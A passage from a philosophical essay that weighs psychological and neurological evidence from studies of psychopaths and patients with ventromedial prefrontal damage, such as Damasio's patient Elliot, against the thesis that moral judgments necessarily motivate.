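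Even when the authorities allowed the act, 78% of participants said that whipping the sailor was not OK, and more said so about abusing prisoners and pulling hair. So the usual pattern is common for some kinds of harm, but not every moral judgment has to fit it. Kelly's results therefore make it risky to infer from one person's answers that he makes no moral judgments. They don't explain why psychopaths and other people answered differently when Blair asked them about the same stories.

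### What the answers imply about premise (1)

Internalists who want to use Blair's 1995 study against premise (1) face a dilemma. If the patients answered sincerely, they thought, as most people do, that hitting someone and taking someone's bag were wrong whatever the teacher said. Their mistake was to think the same about wearing skirts and talking in class. They therefore made moral judgments, though some were strange. If the patients answered insincerely, their answers show little about what they judged to be wrong.

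The patients' explanations are better evidence for internalists, because people who seldom mention victims may not see why hitting is wrong. But people often hold moral opinions for poor reasons or reasons they can't state. A child who says only that hitting is "not allowed" may still think it is wrong, and so may a psychopath.

Externalists can't simply cite the 2012 study in reply, since its participants may have been describing other people's opinions. Dolan and Fullam's study is more useful to them because the boys answered for themselves and in confidence, and those with high scores could usually tell the two kinds of act apart. But the high-scoring group included everyone who scored above 24, so some of them would have fallen below the usual adult cut-off of 30. Dolan and Fullam also didn't test whether the boys were moved by what they said.

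All of these studies compare groups, but one person is enough for the argument from psychopathy. A group can have a lower average even if some of its members answer every question as other people do. To reject premise (1) based on the task, internalists would also have to show that those members don't mean what they say, and correct answers about a school piano can't show that.

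## Do psychopaths judge as others do but care less?

In 2010 the psychologists Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser published "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". If the title is true, externalists have nearly everything they need to refute motivational internalism. In the terms of the argument from psychopathy, a psychopath who knows that robbing a pensioner is wrong presumably judges that it is (premise 1), and if he doesn't care at all, that judgment doesn't move him (premise 2).

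The two halves of the title need different evidence. The experiment tested only what psychopaths judge. The claim that they don't care was an inference from how psychopaths behave, and internalists already accept that they behave badly.

### Verdicts on dilemmas

Cima and colleagues used *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, you can save them by flipping a switch that sends the trolley down a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find the switch more acceptable than the push, although one person dies either way. A common explanation is that the thought of killing someone with your own hands is upsetting. If so, people with shallow emotions should find it easier to approve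 of the push.

The psychopathic offenders in the study answered much as other offenders and healthy people did. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) reports almost no correlation (.02) between psychopathy and approval of the sacrifice in a sample of 32 men.

Koenigs and colleagues (2012) got a different result from 48 male prisoners. Psychopaths were more willing than other prisoners to sacrifice one person when the harm was indirect, as in the switch case. When the harm was direct, psychopaths with little anxiety were the most willing. Marshall and colleagues give an overall correlation of .33 for this study.

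The two studies may not disagree. With a sample of only 32, a correlation of .02 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.33 to .37, which includes the second study's result. The researchers also asked different questions. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, point out that Cima's team asked "Is it moral for you to …?" and Koenigs's team asked "Would you …?" A man might say that he would push and still think it wrong.

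Even if psychopaths do approve of the push more often, it doesn't follow that they make no moral judgments. Someone who says it is right to push the man is making a moral judgment, though perhaps an unusual one. Some utilitarian philosophers, who think we should do whatever produces the most well-being, would make the same judgment.

Giving the same verdicts as other people doesn't prove that psychopaths judge for themselves either, because a psychopath who was only reporting other people's standards might still predict those verdicts correctly. But dilemmas rule out mimicry better than schoolyard stories do, because few people are taught what to say about trolleys and footbridges. Someone who gives sensible answers to a whole series of such cases is probably not repeating phrases he doesn't understand.

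### Accidents and frightened victims

Verdicts on dilemmas depend on many considerations at once. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) separated two of them, a person's intention and the outcome. The study tested 20 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R and 25 who scored 20 or less.

In one of their 48 stories, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. In the accident version, the container says "sugar" but holds poison, and the friend dies. In the attempt version, it says "toxic" but holds sugar, and the friend is fine. The prisoners rated what Grace did from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable). These are the average ratings for each kind of story:

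| What the person did | Psychopaths | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Meant harm and caused it | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Meant harm but caused none | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Caused harm by accident | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Neither meant nor caused harm | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The groups differed only in how they judged accidents. Young and colleagues think most people's reaction to the victim's suffering competes with their knowledge that the person who caused it meant no harm, and that psychopaths react less to the suffering. The difference was barely statistically significant when the researchers compared the two groups of men, but it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories, so it didn't come from one or two odd stories.

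Young's team describe the result as direct evidence of abnormal moral judgment. The judgment is unusual, but it isn't obviously mistaken. Grace had no reason to doubt the label, and many people would agree on reflection that she did nothing wrong. The psychopaths may have reached a more defensible verdict than the other prisoners, even if they did so because they felt less for the friend.

The attempts are more informative about premise (1). When Grace tried to poison someone who came to no harm, the psychopaths condemned her as strongly as the other prisoners did. They evidently understood that an act can be wrong because of the intention behind it, even if it hurts nobody.

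If psychopaths are insensitive to distress, their judgments should differ most about acts that frighten people. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, tested this with students and other members of the community. In their first study, 40 people rated how acceptable it was to say various things to someone. Those with more psychopathic traits rated frightening remarks, such as "You better watch your back", as more acceptable (a correlation of .35). Psychopathic traits did not correlate significantly with how much weight people gave to harm on a general moral questionnaire.

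These two measures are quite different, so Cardinale and Marsh also wrote eight stories, varying separately whether the victim was hurt and whether the victim was afraid. Psychopathic traits again affected judgments about causing fear but hardly affected judgments about physical harm. The samples were small, but the result fits Denham's suggestion that psychopaths know about other people's distress without grasping why it matters. Cardinale and Marsh also quote a psychopathic sex offender, who said of his victims' fear that he had been frightened himself, "and it wasn't unpleasant".

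This might leave a gap in the robber's moral understanding. He may think it wrong to take the pensioner's money or knock her down, but see little wrong in leaving her too frightened to go out. He would still have judged the theft and the violence wrong, and externalists need only one moral judgment without motivation as a counterexample to internalism.

### What a correlation of .16 means

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas, and others tested moral reasoning in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, for example by asking whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Researchers score these tests by the reasons people give or choose, so someone who cites Heinz's own interests scores lower than someone who cites a principle about human life.

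Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual answers to the dilemmas and at .10 with less advanced reasoning, though the second correlation was small enough to be due to chance.

To see how weak these relationships are, imagine 200 people, half high in psychopathy and half low, and suppose that half of the 200 give unusual answers. If psychopathy made no difference, we would expect 50 people in each group to give them. With a correlation of .16, the numbers would be 58 in the high group and 42 in the low group. With a correlation of .10, they would be 55 and 45. You could not tell from a person's answers whether he was a psychopath, and many people high in psychopathy would answer as most other people do.

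The correlations behind these averages also varied widely, from −.41 to .67 across samples, and chance could not explain most of this variation. Published studies averaged .18 and unpublished ones only .03, which might mean that researchers are more likely to publish when they find a difference, although the gap was not quite statistically significant. Only two of the dilemma studies, the small ones by Cima's and Koenigs's teams, used the PCL-R. The others gave questionnaires to students and members of the public.

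Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopaths have at most subtle differences in moral judgment, and no "pronounced and overarching moral deficit". That seems the right reply to anyone who thinks psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. But a weak correlation between psychopathy and moral judgment could also result from a poor test.

Gawronski and Ng (2024) argue in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the usual footbridge dilemma doesn't show why someone approves of pushing the man. The person might care a great deal about the five people on the track, care little about the rule against killing, or generally prefer doing something to doing nothing. To separate these explanations, researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one example, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student volunteering there has caught a rare virus.

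| Should you do it? | Judging only by consequences | Judging only by moral norms | Always preferring inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a drug that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and old people | Yes | No | No |
| Give her a drug that will kill her but stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | No | No | No |
| Send her home to save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | Yes | Yes | No |
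| Send her home to save her life, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | No | Yes | No |

From a person's answers to many such sets, the researchers estimate three numbers between 0 and 1. *C* is the probability that consequences settle the answer. *N* is the probability that a moral norm settles it if consequences don't. *I* is the probability that the person chooses inaction if neither does. The chance that someone will give the drug in the first version, which resembles the footbridge case, is then:

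C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose Ann has C = 0.3, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5. Her chance of giving the drug is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5), or 44%. Bob cares less about both consequences and norms, with C = 0.1, N = 0.2 and I = 0.5. His chance is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 46%. An ordinary trolley study would find almost no difference between them, because caring less about the rule against killing makes Bob more likely to give the drug, while caring less about the people it would save makes him less likely to.

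People with psychopathic traits seem rather like Bob. When Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies that used this method, psychopathy correlated at −.45 with sensitivity to moral norms and at about −.15 with sensitivity to consequences. In the imaginary group of 200, a correlation of .45 would mean that nearly three quarters of the high scorers gave unusual answers, compared with just over a quarter of the low scorers.

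The larger figure calls for caution because it comes from students and online participants who described their own personalities, and critics have questioned the method. *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*, a reply to Gawronski and his colleagues that reanalyses some of their data on psychopathy, argues that people may interpret ambiguous dilemmas differently from the researchers. For example, someone who doubts that the drug will kill the student would appear insensitive to the norm against killing. Still, the pooled result makes it hard to maintain that people high in psychopathic traits judge exactly as everyone else does.

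### Their own standards or society's?

Luke and Gawronski came close to testing the inverted-commas reply directly in *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*. They gave American workers on Mechanical Turk dilemmas like the one about the student. They asked some participants whether they personally found the action acceptable, and others whether society would.

If people high in psychopathy differ from others only because they misunderstand what society accepts, their traits should equally affect their answers about what society accepts and what they personally accept. If they understand what society accepts but have different standards of their own, their traits should affect only their answers about what they personally accept.

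High scorers' weaker response to consequences seemed to come mainly from a different idea of what society accepts, while their greater readiness to act seemed to come from their own standards. Both their idea of what society accepts and their own standards contributed to their weaker response to moral norms.

If psychopaths use moral words only to report other people's standards, then a psychopath who says what he finds acceptable is saying what he thinks society finds acceptable. His traits should then affect his answers about his own view and about society's view equally. But in this study the traits had an additional effect on the personal answers, at least about norms and about acting. So as a group, the high scorers weren't only reporting what they took to be public opinion.

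This is better evidence against the reporting version of the reply than anything from the moral/conventional task, but it has limits. The participants were online workers who varied in psychopathic traits, not diagnosed psychopaths. Each answered only one of the two questions, so we can't identify anyone whose own standards differed from those he attributed to society. Someone who defers to others about what "wrong" means would still call the resulting opinion his own. And internalists could say that "I find it acceptable" expresses only a lack of opposition, which even someone with no moral opinions could truthfully report.

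The result is also awkward for externalists. If high scorers have their own standards, those standards are unusual partly because they are less strict about moral norms. A man who thinks robbing pensioners is acceptable, and robs one, is not an amoralist, because his judgment doesn't conflict with his conduct. He has bad moral opinions, or none. He would be a counterexample to internalism only if he condemned the robbery himself.

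Psychopaths appear to condemn some acts. Those in Young's study gave deliberate harm an average rating of 1.4, close to the lowest possible, although the researchers didn't ask whether participants were giving their own opinion or society's. But we can't assume that a psychopath condemns his own crimes. When he says "I know it's wrong", he may mean that other people think it's wrong, though he doesn't.

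### What people would do and who they want to be

There is much less evidence for the other half of Cima's title, that psychopaths "don't care." In the most relevant experiment, Tassy and colleagues gave 102 French students ten dilemmas and asked, for each, whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and you could divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep.

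Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. The effect came from the traits concerned with emotion and manipulation, not those concerned with impulsive or antisocial behaviour. These traits seem to change what people are willing to do without changing what they think is right.

If psychopaths judge as others do but care less, we might have found a gap between judgment and motivation. But in Tassy and colleagues' study, the effect of the total psychopathy score on choice was barely significant, and they analysed judgment and choice separately without testing whether the effects differed. Other studies have linked such traits to judgments too. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane and colleagues report that people who scored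 higher on the emotional side of psychopathy tended to think the sacrifice less wrong (r = −.32). Gawronski and Ng describe similar results whether people are asked what is acceptable or what they would do.

Even if the French result is sound, it doesn't show that anyone was unmoved by their moral judgement. A student who said she would divert the fumes despite thinking it unacceptable might do so with great reluctance. She was also only predicting her own behaviour, which people often do badly.

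Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010), in *Moral identity in psychopathy*, measured something closer to how much people care. They asked volunteers on a research website how important it was to them to be caring, fair, hard-working and so on. People with more psychopathic traits attached much less importance to these qualities. On another questionnaire, they also gave less importance to being honest or generous, but as much as anyone else to being funny, logical or athletic, so their lower concern didn't extend to every kind of trait.

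In a second study, with 214 other volunteers, Glenn and colleagues added a set of dilemmas. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of villagers unless you smother your own crying baby. The link between psychopathic traits and a weak moral identity remained when the researchers controlled for people's answers to the dilemmas. This supports the idea that some people make fairly ordinary moral judgments but don't see being moral as an important part of who they are.

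However, internalism doesn't require anyone to want to be a moral person. Smith would even regard too much interest in one's own goodness as a fault. A man might have no wish to think of himself as kind and still be slightly reluctant to hurt a stranger. The scores also show only that some people care less than others, not that anyone is completely indifferent.

Brain research offers similar evidence. Harma Meffert and colleagues found that regions associated with empathy responded normally in psychopaths who were told to feel what a person felt when their hand was slapped. Empathy is not the same as moral motivation, but people who can feel for others when asked may not be wholly without concern.

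### What would show that someone was not moved at all?

The robbery and a long criminal record show only that other motives were stronger than any moral motive the robber had. Eggers's imaginary choice between two worlds removes those competing motives, and a real experiment could come close to it.

Suppose a researcher has good reason to think that the robber sincerely judges it wrong to take money from a stranger. She then lets him choose repeatedly between two buttons. Both pay him the same amount, but the left one also takes a pound from a stranger. The researcher sees only how many times he pressed each button, and nobody will ever know which one he pressed on any particular occasion.

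If his judgment doesn't move him, he should press the left button about half the time, and every time once the researcher adds a penny to what it pays him. A man with a faint moral motive should press the right button more often, and might want more than a penny to switch. The researcher would also need a comparison, such as a button that takes a pound from a machine, to check that he isn't just avoiding the left-hand side.

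An experiment like this would also give a numerical result. If the robber pressed the left button 50 times out of 100, his true rate could still be anywhere between about 40% and 60%. After 10,000 presses with an even split, it would have to be between 49% and 51%. The researcher could never prove that the rate was exactly 50%, but she could show that any motive was too weak to be worth a penny to him. An internalist who still insisted that the motive existed would be claiming very little.

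None of the studies of psychopaths described here did anything like this. The researchers who asked about wrongness in detail didn't measure motives, and those who measured something like motives used hypothetical choices or questions about personality. Premise (2) therefore has far less experimental support than premise (1). It is plausible mainly because clinicians describe psychopaths as people who seem to hurt others without hesitation.

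### Is the moral deficit exaggerated?

The belief that psychopaths are incapable of moral judgment is much older than the experiments. Sackris traces it to the American physician Benjamin Rush, who in 1786 described a man called Servin as a prodigy in science and art with no appreciation of moral norms. Cleckley later compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. Sackris thinks researchers have tried to confirm this belief ever since and have mostly failed.

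In a 2013 review, Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong also found no evidence of "severe moral cognition deficits". In 2020, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research on diagnosed psychopaths and concluded that they seem "equally capable" of making moral judgments. Sackris adds that Blair's famous finding about moral and conventional rules depended on the answers of just six men.

Sackris goes too far in saying that every attempt to replicate Blair's finding has failed. Dolan and Fullam, for example, found a partial difference when the teacher permitted the act. And even if no study has demonstrated a serious deficit, that doesn't show that psychopaths are equally capable, since small studies often miss real differences. The evidence does seem strong enough to reject the idea that psychopaths in general can't make moral judgments, but they may still have a narrower problem, perhaps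 with other people's fear.

Sackris also argues that a purely moral deficit is unlikely because the brain has no special faculty for moral judgment. People seem to judge whether an act is wrong with the same general abilities they use for many other judgments, so damage to those abilities should affect far more than morality. Similarly, someone whose emotions were too weak to support moral judgments should also have trouble choosing food or clothes.

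A general ability can fail on one subject if it lacks the right information. A woman who has lost her sense of smell may be bad at telling whether milk has gone off, although nobody has a special faculty for judging milk. Similarly, if psychopaths respond too little to distress, they might misjudge cruelty but reason normally about everything else.

Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, suggests a way to reconcile the clinical picture with the experiments. Theories that explain psychopathy by a lack of emotion often seem to assume that psychopaths have no relevant emotions, and so predict that they can't make moral judgments. Larsen thinks both claims are exaggerated. Psychopaths may have weaker emotions than other people, and their moral judgments may differ only to a corresponding degree.

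Larsen develops this using Prinz's theory that thinking murder is wrong means being disposed to feel bad about it. On such a theory, someone who is only weakly disposed to feel bad might make a weak moral judgment, just as a person can mildly disapprove of something. The small differences that Marshall and colleagues found fit this view better than the idea that psychopaths are morally blind.

Externalists need psychopaths who make moral judgments but have no moral motivation. If psychopathy only weakens both, a psychopath might mildly disapprove of robbery and be very slightly reluctant to rob, as internalists would expect. Larsen doesn't show that every psychopath is like this, and one with no emotional response to robbery might still judge it wrong if Prinz's theory is mistaken. But critics who reject the old picture of the psychopath shouldn't keep only its claim that psychopaths have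 no moral motivation, which externalism needs.

### Who the participants were

Most of these studies had to compromise between finding real psychopaths and getting honest answers. Psychopaths often lie, and those in prison, like Blair's patients, may want to seem normal in the hope of release. If they conceal unusual opinions, studies of them will underestimate how different their judgments are.

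Students who answer anonymously have less reason to lie, but hardly any of them are psychopaths. In Tassy's study, 91 of the 102 students were women, and the average psychopathy score was 49 on a scale from 26 to 104. Even a score of 65, the midpoint of the scale, would have been unusually high for the group. It is risky to infer from these students what someone with no remorse would say, because moral motivation may disappear only in extreme psychopathy, which a study of students would miss.

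Prison studies are hard to generalise from for a different reason. Young's team tested only white men, because earlier work had found several deficits in white psychopathic prisoners that did not appear in African American prisoners with similar psychopathy scores. So even a robust finding about psychopaths may hold for only some people who meet the definition.

The label "psychopathy" may also cover several conditions, so an average across them might not describe any of them. Researchers often distinguish primary psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness and often emotional turmoil. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, a study of undergraduates, found that those high in primary psychopathy were less inclined to reject harmful acts. Those high in secondary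 psychopathy tended to have trouble identifying their own feelings, which made them less concerned to avoid harm. They were also more inclined to choose whatever produced the best outcome.

In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski separated psychopathic traits more finely. They found that people with stronger interpersonal and affective traits tended to respond less to moral norms. If they are right, a man who reaches 30 on the PCL-R mainly through impulsiveness and a long criminal record may be a poor subject for testing internalism. Jalava and colleagues worry, more radically, that psychopaths may be "united by nothing more than their moral transgressions" (quoted in Sackris).

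In *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), Jalava and Griffiths argue that philosophers have often misread this research. They mainly dispute the claim that psychopaths are not morally responsible because experiments have shown serious defects in their moral reasoning. They think a careful reading of the experiments does not show such defects. The same criticism applies to internalists who cite Blair's work as proof that psychopaths lack moral concepts.

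Externalists can make the opposite mistake. They may conclude that psychopaths make normal moral judgments because a study found no difference between 14 or 20 of them and a comparison group, and then add, from general knowledge of psychopaths' crimes, that they don't care. But the men who gave normal answers in the study may not be the ones who don't care.

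## Adults who lose moral motivation through brain damage

*Acquired sociopathy* is a loss of social and moral conduct after damage in adulthood to the ventromedial (VM) prefrontal cortex, which lies on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Some externalists prefer patients with VM damage to psychopaths as counterexamples, because the patients had years of ordinary moral life in which to master moral concepts. Internalists can say of almost any psychopath that he never learned what "wrong" means, but that is harder to say of these patients.

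### What Elliot still knew

The best-known patient is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a successful career and a happy marriage until he developed a brain tumour and surgeons removed it. Afterwards he went into business with a disreputable partner, ignored his friends' warnings and lost all his savings. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again. According to an early medical report quoted by Jasser in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (2017), Elliot needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some days just shaving and washing his hair. Yet his intelligence, memory and language were normal or better.

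Damasio wondered whether Elliot had forgotten the rules he was breaking. Damasio and his student Paul Eslinger asked Elliot, for example, whether he would steal if he needed cash and almost certainly wouldn't be caught. Elliot answered much as the researchers would have. Jeffrey Saver then gave him five longer tests, and Saver and Damasio published the results in 1991.

| What Elliot had to do | How he did |
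|---|---|
| Suggest solutions to four social problems, such as how to calm a spouse whose flower pot you have broken | As well as the comparison group |
| Describe what might happen in four tempting situations, such as when a bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Explain how people in ten stories reached a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood | No sign of difficulty |
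| Look at 30 cartoons of people together and pick the likeliest outcome of each | As well as the comparison group |
| Solve moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying wife, and justify the answers | Stage 4/5 out of 5 |

The last test is a version of Kohlberg's interview. People at stage 1 think about obedience and punishment, those at stage 4 about upholding the social order, and those at stage 5 about things like individual rights. Elliot was on the border between stages 4 and 5. According to figures Damasio cites, only 11% of middle-class American men get beyond stage 4 by age 36.

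May's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that patients with VM damage typically score high on Kohlberg's tests, but Saver and Damasio tested only one patient, Elliot. By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with similar damage. All of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions, but that doesn't show that they could all reason about morality as well as Elliot.

### What he no longer felt

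Elliot described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio thought he was suffering more from hearing about it than Elliot was. Elliot also said he no longer had any reaction, good or bad, to subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him.

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, looked for a physical sign of this change. Like Blair in his experiment with psychopaths, they measured changes in skin conductance. Participants watched hundreds of slides, mostly dull scenery or abstract patterns, with an occasional disturbing picture. People without frontal damage, including patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, responded strongly to the disturbing pictures, but the patients with frontal damage didn't respond.

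Their skin did react normally to a loud noise, so the response still worked. They had also paid attention to the pictures, since they could describe afterwards what was frightening or sad about them. One patient volunteered that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but they hadn't.

A card game designed by Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara showed a similar gap between what patients knew and what they did. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but sometimes impose penalties as high as $1,250. The other two pay only $50 a card but have much smaller penalties. Most players prefer the $100 decks at first and switch within about thirty cards. Patients with VM damage kept going back to the $100 decks and were bankrupt halfway through the game. Elliot wanted to win, and by the end he knew which decks were bad, but he did just as badly when he played again a few months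 later.

### Roskies's argument

The philosopher Adina Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, calls such patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Patients with VM damage make moral judgments. They learned moral concepts before the injury, still reason well about moral problems, and give the same answers as other people.
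2. These judgments don't move them at all, as their conduct and their flat skin responses suggest.
3. If internalism is true in any substantive form, anyone who judges that it is right to do something is motivated to do it.

Therefore internalism is false in every substantive form.

Many internalists would reject (3) and say that moral judgments motivate people only under certain conditions. Roskies argues that if they weaken their thesis enough to allow for these patients, it is no longer philosophically interesting, and if they don't, the patients show that it is false.

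But a weaker thesis can still be interesting. Smith's conditional version, for example, conflicts with externalism. Elliot threatens this version only if he is practically rational, and he doesn't seem to be, since he wants to win but keeps drawing from decks he knows will ruin him. Roskies's argument is a much greater threat to unconditional internalism, whose defenders have to reject (1) or (2).

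### Do the patients believe what they say?

The philosopher Michael Cholbi rejects (1) because he doubts that the patients believe the moral claims they make. He accepts that they understand moral concepts and aren't using moral words in inverted commas, which are the points critics of (1) usually dispute. Roskies answers him point by point in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006).

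Cholbi's first point is that people can reason well about claims they don't believe. An atheist can work out what we ought to do if God has forbidden usury. Perhaps the patients accept only conditional claims, such as "If slavery is wrong, then so is selling people." Roskies replies that this wouldn't let them answer the question "Is it wrong to sell people?" To say yes, they also have to accept that slavery is wrong. Cholbi suggests they merely suppose it. But then he has to explain how a brain injury could turn people's moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

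Cholbi also argues that the patients' conduct is better evidence of their beliefs than their words are, since people who believe something characteristically behave as if it were true. Roskies asks what "characteristically" means. If it means that everyone with a moral belief is motivated to act on it, Cholbi is assuming internalism. If it means only that most people are, the patients could be exceptions.

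Cholbi's most original argument is that patients with VM damage might be mistaken about their own moral beliefs. They have trouble understanding other people's minds, and people may use the same abilities to find out what they themselves believe. Roskies points out that the studies Cholbi cites found a problem only with emotions. The patients were bad at recognising a faux pas, which requires a sense of how a remark will make someone feel, but they performed normally on tests of recognising that someone has a false belief. She adds that people can know they believe something without being able to attribute the belief to anyone else. Fermat, for example, presumably knew that he believed his last theorem when he had no reason to think anyone else did.

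These are good answers, and Roskies can also explain how the patients might have kept their beliefs. In her view, people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to retain or use them. The region normally connects moral thoughts to the systems that produce emotion and motivation, and the injury breaks that connection. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories but still remember their earlier lives and clearly believe what they remember.

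Victor Kumar objects that unless externalism is true, the patients' intact language and knowledge don't show that they make moral judgments. If a moral judgment consists partly of a motive, an injury that destroys the motive destroys the judgment too, however much the patient still knows. Roskies similarly objects that Cholbi has no reason to deny that the patients have moral beliefs unless he presupposes internalism.

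The patients' histories seem to give Roskies a slight advantage. Internalists and externalists can agree that Elliot thought stealing was wrong before his operation. Now he gives the same answers as other people and can defend them. He noticed that his feelings had changed, so if he had also lost his moral opinions, one might expect him to have noticed that too.

### Judging what to do now

Kennett and Fine raise a more serious problem for (1). They think internalism is about the judgments people make about themselves in the situation they are actually in, such as "I ought to give this money back." In Saver's tests, Elliot answered questions about characters in stories. After suggesting plenty of sensible solutions in one session, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Jasser also lists difficulty applying abstract moral claims to oneself as an effect of VM damage.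 If the patients never conclude that they themselves ought to do something, their lack of motivation doesn't refute internalism.

Roskies's account of the injury suggests an answer. Suppose Elliot believes that people should return the excess if a bank gives them too much money, and he knows that his bank has just done so. He needs only a simple inference to conclude that he should return it, and his reasoning is excellent. His remark doesn't show that he couldn't draw this conclusion, because it concerned a choice between several acceptable options, not whether something was wrong. Still, a counterexample to internalism needs an actual judgment, and Damasio doesn't describe an occasion when Elliot thought "I ought not to do this" and did it anyway.

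Kennett and Philip Gerrans later argued that people's ability to imagine themselves in their past and possible futures is important for moral agency and moral judgment, and that philosophers had overlooked this. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can make moral judgments without being a moral agent. This seems right, since a man who can't plan his life around repaying a loan may still think he ought to repay it.

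### Is the motive really gone?

The evidence for (2) is weaker. Yang, in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, argues that it is probably a mistake to use skin conductance to measure motivation. People looking at a slide of an accident can't do anything about it, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they would be moved to help. People can also be motivated without being aroused, as when someone finds a wallet and calmly hands it in.

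Roskies could reply that the flat skin response is a symptom of the broken connection. She thinks the ventromedial cortex feeds the systems for both emotion and motivation, so damage to it should affect both. But when she answers Cholbi's argument about self-knowledge, she points out that the brain often has more than one pathway for the same task. If moral judgment also has more than one pathway to motivation, the injury could leave patients with a weak motive instead of none.

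Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, thinks that when patients with VM damage are deciding how to act, they form weaker judgments about what they ought to do than other people do. In her view, these judgments therefore motivate them less, and their desires for larger and more immediate rewards outweigh that motivation.

Some results from the card game fit her view. Just after a penalty, the patients avoided the deck it came from, as other players did, and only later went back to it. Bechara also tried a version in which every card cost money and rewards came only occasionally, and the patients played about as well as anyone else. They evidently still had some motive to protect their money. But the game tests prudence, and a person might still care about his own money after he has stopped caring whether he cheats other people.

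Jasser thinks these patients aren't clear counterexamples to internalism, because they neglect their own interests as well as other people's. She proposes that internalism should be a claim about all judgments of what one ought to do, not just moral ones. This doesn't remove the problem, because anyone who is unmoved by all such judgments is unmoved by the moral ones too. But she is right that much of the patients' conduct isn't specifically immoral. Elliot was bad at business and an unreliable worker, but Damasio doesn't describe him doing anything like robbing someone, so we know little about whether he would have been reluctant to.

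### Elliot and the robber

| | Patients with VM damage | Psychopaths |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | A brain injury in adulthood, after a normal upbringing | No such injury; behavioural problems often begin in childhood |
| Grasp of moral concepts | Acquired before the injury; apparently intact in Elliot | Disputed; they may not see why other people's distress matters |
| Emotion | Flat since the injury; some remember feeling more | Shallow, perhaps for as long as they can remember |
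| Conduct | Reckless and irresponsible, but rarely very violent | Manipulative and callous, sometimes violent for gain |

The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries before they were 16 months old. Both behaved very badly towards other people despite normal basic cognitive abilities. Roskies thinks such early damage prevents people from learning moral concepts at all, which may also partly explain why psychopaths differ from Elliot.

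Patients injured as adults don't always have perfect moral understanding either. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Philosophers disagree about whether such patients can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Roskies says they seem able to, but Jasser lists insensitivity to the distinction as a symptom.

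Liane Young and her colleagues found that patients with VM damage differed from other people in moral judgment itself. In *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010), the patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently. The psychopaths in Young's later study condemned failed attempts as strongly as other prisoners did, so their judgments on this point were closer to normal than the patients' were.

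Even so, the patients with brain damage are harder than psychopaths for unconditional internalists to explain, though easier for internalists who require only that a person once cared. A psychopath plausibly never had any moral opinions of his own. But internalists who say that Elliot has none must hold that his illness or the operation took away opinions he had held for years, although he can still state and defend them better than most people. The evidence that he has no moral motive at all is incomplete, as is the evidence about psychopaths.

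## Are psychopaths irrational?

If the robber sincerely judges that robbing pensioners is wrong, but this judgment doesn't move him at all, he refutes unconditional internalism. Michael Smith can accept this, because his internalism covers only people who are practically rational, and reply that the robber is irrational. The strength of this reply depends on what "irrational" means and on whether anything besides the robber's indifference shows that he is irrational.

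### What Smith requires

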